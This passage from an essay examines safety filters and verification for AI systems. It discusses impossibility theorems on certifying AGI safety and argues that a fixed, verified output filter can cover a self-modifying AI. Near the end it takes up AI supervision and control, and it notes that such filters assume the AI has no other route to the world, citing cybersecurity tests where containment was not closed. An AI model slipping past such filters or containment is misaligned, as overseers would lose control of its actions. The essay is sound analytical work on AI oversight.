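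Filters on learned representations have so far done better than no filter, but they have not come close to a guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy's robot arm, whose filter used a learned summary of camera images, still failed in 13% of trials. For dialogue, the evidence in Bajcsy and Fisac's paper is anecdotal. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to make popcorn, and it identified a possible harm to the user because the bowl or the plate might not be microwave-safe. A language model could perhaps supply the margin l(z) in this way, but a few examples do not show how often it would miss a hazard.

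### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Some critics argue that a proof of safety for general AI is mathematically impossible. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

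The argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always stop, and write a program G that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. If A never makes a false claim, it cannot give the first answer, and so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be certain that G stops, but A can never say so. (This version assumes that A always gives the same answer and gives it in finite time. The full proof drops both conditions.)

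The theorem shows that a safe system must decline some questions that people can answer. Similarly, a verifier can refuse some safe outputs and still be sound. The designer who certified the interval from −2 to 2 also gave up states that were actually safe. Panigrahy and Sharan say that practical systems can rely on less strict definitions, although they prove a similar result for systems that only have to state accurate probabilities.

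In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. Restricting the question to finite computers does not help, because no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on all finite configurations. He concedes that an exhaustive search can settle the matter for any single configuration, though it may take impossibly long, as a complete analysis of chess would.

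These results concern a verifier that must give the right answer about every program. An engineer who designs a system to be verifiable does not need such a verifier, because theirs can reject anything it cannot prove safe. In the running example, a filter that keeps the next state between −3.5 and 3.5 is safe with any program that proposes corrections, even one whose behaviour no algorithm can predict.

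Gumbau Mezquita also proves, under some technical conditions, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe AI system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem does not support so broad a conclusion. If a fixed, verified filter checks every output of an AI that replaces its planning program every day, a single proof covers all the versions, even if the AI's behaviour never stops changing.

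He counts this kind of shielding as a sacrifice, in which the designer gives up some generality, speed or exactness. It is one, since the AI is not allowed to change the filter. He also argues that supervision by a second AI only repeats the problem, because a supervisor capable of checking a general AI would have to be just as general. That is true of a supervisor that has to judge everything about the first AI, but checking proofs is a much smaller task, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it.

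The proof for the filter assumes that every output passes through it and that the AI cannot reach the world in any other way. Anthropic's testers relied on a similar assumption in the cybersecurity tests that turned out not to be closed.
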